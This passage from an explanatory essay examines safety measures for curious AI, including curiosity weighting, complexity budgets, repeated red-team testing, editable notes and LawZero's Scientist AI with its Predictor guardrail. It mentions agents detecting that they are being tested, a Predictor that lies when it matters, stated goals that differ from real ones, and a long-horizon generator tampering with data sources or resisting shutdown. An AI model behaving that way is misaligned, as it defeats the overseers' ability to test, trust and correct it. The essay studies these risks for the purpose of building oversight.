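When the curious policy scores worse at the task than the other policy, the program raises α, which makes the task count for more, and when it scores better, the program lowers α. Dividing the formula by 1 + α turns it back into E + wC, with w = 1/(1 + α), so curiosity has a weight of 1 when α is 0 and 0.1 when α is 9.

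The researchers tested the method on more than 60 video games. It succeeded both where rewards were frequent and where they were rare, while earlier algorithms had managed only one or the other. Hong said a problem that used to take about a week could now take a few hours. In 2024, Hong, Agrawal and Chi-Chang Lee extended the approach from curiosity to other rewards that give an agent hints about how to do its task.

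If the laboratory's AI had to find a cheaper catalyst, this method would stop it from neglecting that task to study glowing residues, but the owners would lose some side discoveries.

However, the method wasn't designed for safety, and it can't restrain an AI that has no task. Without a task, E is always zero, so changing the weight w doesn't change which experiment earns the most. For example, an experiment worth 3 bits beats one worth 1 bit whether w is 1 or 0.1.

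A lower weight on curiosity makes the AI more careful only if the reward also counts damage. Suppose an experiment would yield 2 bits but has a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would subtract 100 points from the reward. The expected damage is 1 point, a figure that depends on someone's estimate of the accident's probability. With a weight of 1, the experiment scores 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the AI runs it. With a weight of 0.4, it scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 points, so the AI does not run it.

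### How fast novelty may grow

Sheth and colleagues suggest giving an open-ended system a *complexity budget*, which limits how much or how quickly its products may change from one to the next, so that people can keep up.

Suppose a chemistry experiment has eight settings, such as solvent and temperature, each with six possible values. That makes 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible experiments. If the AI may change only one setting of an approved experiment at a time, it has 8 × 5 = 40 options for the next one, and a chemist can review them all.

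Some discoveries will take longer. If a new catalyst works only in a new solvent, the AI has to change one of them first and run an experiment that fails, which delays the discovery by one step. But if the owners also require every step to improve on the last, the AI will never find the combination, for the same reason that robots selected for closeness to the exit got stuck in the maze.

A budget that pauses a search for human review can create a lot of work for reviewers when the search needs many attempts. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, a program that took about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. If it had paused every 1,000 iterations, people would have had to do about 1,000 reviews.

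A small change can be unsafe. Methanol has one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms fewer than ethanol, the alcohol in wine, but it is far more poisonous. Sheth and colleagues say that a measure of novelty should therefore consider how close a product comes to breaking a safety constraint, as well as how much it differs from earlier products. Small changes also add up. After eight steps, the laboratory's AI may have changed every setting, so the chemists should compare its latest experiment with the original as well as with the previous one.

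### Testing the AI repeatedly

A safety test covers the AI as it was on the day of the test. Sheth and colleagues want tests that change with the system, and red teams (people or programs that try to make a system fail) that attack the whole process of exploration rather than one version of the AI.

The laboratory could save a copy of its AI every week and test the copy in a simulation. For example, a fake supplier might offer it a banned chemical. The software behind the island can already save and restore a world and the agents in it, which makes such tests practical.

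Rare failures take many tests to find. If the AI accepts the banned chemical 1 per cent of the time, 299 independent tests are needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. At 0.1 per cent, the number is nearly 3,000. Some agents on the island also detected that they were in an experiment, and an AI that detects this may behave better than usual.

Testing by itself doesn't rule out any discovery, but the owners may have to hold back new skills until the AI has passed, which slows everything down.

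Safety training could also continue as the AI changes. Sheth and colleagues point out that existing methods for this assume a bounded task, and they suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system. But an overseer that keeps changing needs supervision too, so it helps the owners only if it is easier to predict than the AI it monitors.

### Goals and memories that people can read

The island agents stored their knowledge as notes in ordinary English. When Cloos and colleagues deleted specific notes, the agents lost the corresponding skills. This is the most direct evidence that people can correct a self-directed agent by editing what it has learned.

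The notes were also fairly accurate. Eight agents wrote that they had climbed the Spire, and recordings of their movements confirmed all eight climbs. Twelve wrote down a technique for jumping onto platforms, and the only agent that didn't, Agent 12, never stood on a platform. Someone who read only the notes would have had a good idea of what each agent could do.

A laboratory would make this harder. The agents' files grew steadily over the thirty hours, and the agents rarely deleted anything. After a year, the laboratory's AI might have more notes than its owners could read. The island agents also saved programs, so a person who deleted a written technique might overlook a program that still carried it out. If the AI's language model had learned from its training data how to make a poison, deleting a note about the poison wouldn't remove that knowledge.

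The owners could also require the AI to write down each goal, and its reasons for choosing it, before it acts. Sheth and colleagues recommend such readable reasoning for detecting failures. But the stated goal may not be the one that drives the behaviour, and a strict requirement would exclude any promising hunch the AI couldn't put into words.

### An AI without goals of its own

All these measures restrain an AI that has a drive to learn. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build one without that drive. He founded the non-profit LawZero to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that models the world but has no preferences about what happens in it.

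Scientist AI wouldn't be curious in any of the senses described so far. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A curious agent would look for an experiment to decide between them, whereas Scientist AI would only average their predictions.

Its main part is the Predictor, which takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. Two features of its training are supposed to keep it free of goals:

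- *Contextualisation*: A program rewrites the training text to separate facts from claims. If a supplier's website calls a solvent harmless, the Predictor learns as a fact only that the supplier wrote this. It has to estimate for itself whether the solvent is harmless. This gives it less reason to imitate the people who wrote the text, including their ambitions.
- *Consequence invariance*: Nothing in the training depends on what the Predictor's answers lead to. If it predicts that a reaction will fail and the chemists therefore give up on it, the Predictor gets no credit for having been right.

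The Predictor also works as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor compares the risk of harm if people see the answer with the risk if they don't. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55 per cent chance of working, but also estimates a 30 per cent chance that revealing this would cause harm, so the system declines to answer.

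The same check could block dangerous actions by another AI, such as the one in the laboratory. It could also block useful research there, since a laboratory working on an antidote might need to know how the toxin forms. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding controls that are partly independent of the Predictor. For example, a valve that opens at 10 bar protects the vessel even if the Predictor is wrong.

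### How strong is the safety argument?

A Predictor could in principle be accurate in most cases but lie when it mattered. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they do in training, R is the highest chance, in any group, of picking a dangerous Predictor at random. C is the most that training can multiply this chance. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

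Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a large harmful plan would require many false answers that all fit together, and few random Predictors would give them. They also argue that C is small because consequence invariance removes any signal that would lead training towards such a plan. Both arguments are plausible, but the proof doesn't establish them.

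The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor. The paper lists what contextualisation has to achieve but doesn't give a finished method for it.

### What LawZero has built

By late 2026, LawZero had a theory, some early research and a lot of money, but no finished Scientist AI. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In July 2026, it announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million.

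In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that LawZero plans to train small models from scratch by the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to retrain existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees.

In late November, LawZero's research page listed papers on the theory and a study of whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity, but no Scientist AI that outsiders could test. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

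### How it would propose experiments

A system that is content not to know seems a poor scientist. Bengio's earlier proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deals with this by giving the search for information to a separate component, the experiment generator. The research cycle would go like this:

1. Scientist AI assigns probabilities to competing theories.
2. The generator proposes experiments, favouring those with a high expected information gain.
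3. The guardrail rejects dangerous or unethical ones.
4. People carry out the rest and add the results to the data.

Suppose the laboratory's catalyst keeps failing, and moisture and heat are equally likely explanations. The chemists could test it in dry air, where the catalyst has a 90 per cent chance of working if moisture is the cause but only a 10 per cent chance if heat is. Either result would leave one explanation with a probability of 0.9. The uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. Repeating the usual run would provide no information, because the catalyst would be expected to fail under either explanation.

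The generator would be a GFlowNet, a type of neural network that samples options in proportion to their score instead of always choosing the best. If three experiments were expected to yield 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 bits of information, they would make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its proposals. *GFlowNets for AI-driven scientific discovery* recommends this approach because it produces a diverse set of informative experiments. To save computation, another network would learn to estimate information gain by training on imaginary experiments, with outcomes the Scientist AI generates from its own theories.

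### Does choosing experiments bring goals back?

Many curious agents are rewarded for information gain. If the generator searches for information gain, people carry out the experiments, and the results go back into the data, then the whole arrangement looks a lot like a curious agent that acts through people.

The 2025 proposal accepts part of this objection. It warns that asking the system for plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, and that the system might try to tamper with its information sources. It proposes excluding tampering from the allowed experiments and treating the AI's own computer as outside the world the experiment concerns.

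How dangerous the generator would be depends largely on how far ahead it plans. If it gets a score for one experiment at a time, building extra robot arms earns it nothing, because arms reveal nothing by themselves. It also has no reason to resist a shutdown that would prevent later experiments. But chemists often have to do uninformative work first, such as spending a week making a compound they want to test. A generator that got a score for a whole research programme could plan this work, but it would also have a reason to propose more arms. With a short-sighted generator, people have to do the long-term planning themselves.

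Fornasiere and colleagues also argue that the part that generates ideas need not be neutral, as long as a neutral Predictor checks what it produces. Even if the generator acquired something like a goal, the Predictor would assess each experiment's risks, and the new results would affect the Predictor only in a later round of training. This is a good reply if the Predictor is neutral and accurate, but a generator that searches widely may come across dangerous experiments that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe.

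The design is also slower. A laboratory will run fewer experiments if its AI has to wait for chemists than if the AI controls the robots. A reader commenting on Wiblin's interview argues that an AI that doesn't gather its own data may learn less about the world, and that even an adviser that knew as much as a rival AI would lose to it if the rival could act for itself.

Bengio proposes turning the Predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would probably achieve the user's goal safely. In *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, Pomeroy and Whiting quote him as hoping for later systems that act in the world but have "a kind of internal inhibition". He told Wiblin that similar mathematics can make such agents safe, but the proof published in July 2026 doesn't cover them.

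The laboratory's owners would also be tempted to save time. Once the guardrail had approved a few thousand experiments without an accident, they might let the robots carry out every approved proposal automatically. The AI would then choose experiments, run them and learn from the results without waiting for anyone, and the owners would depend on the guardrail to find the problems the chemists used to catch.
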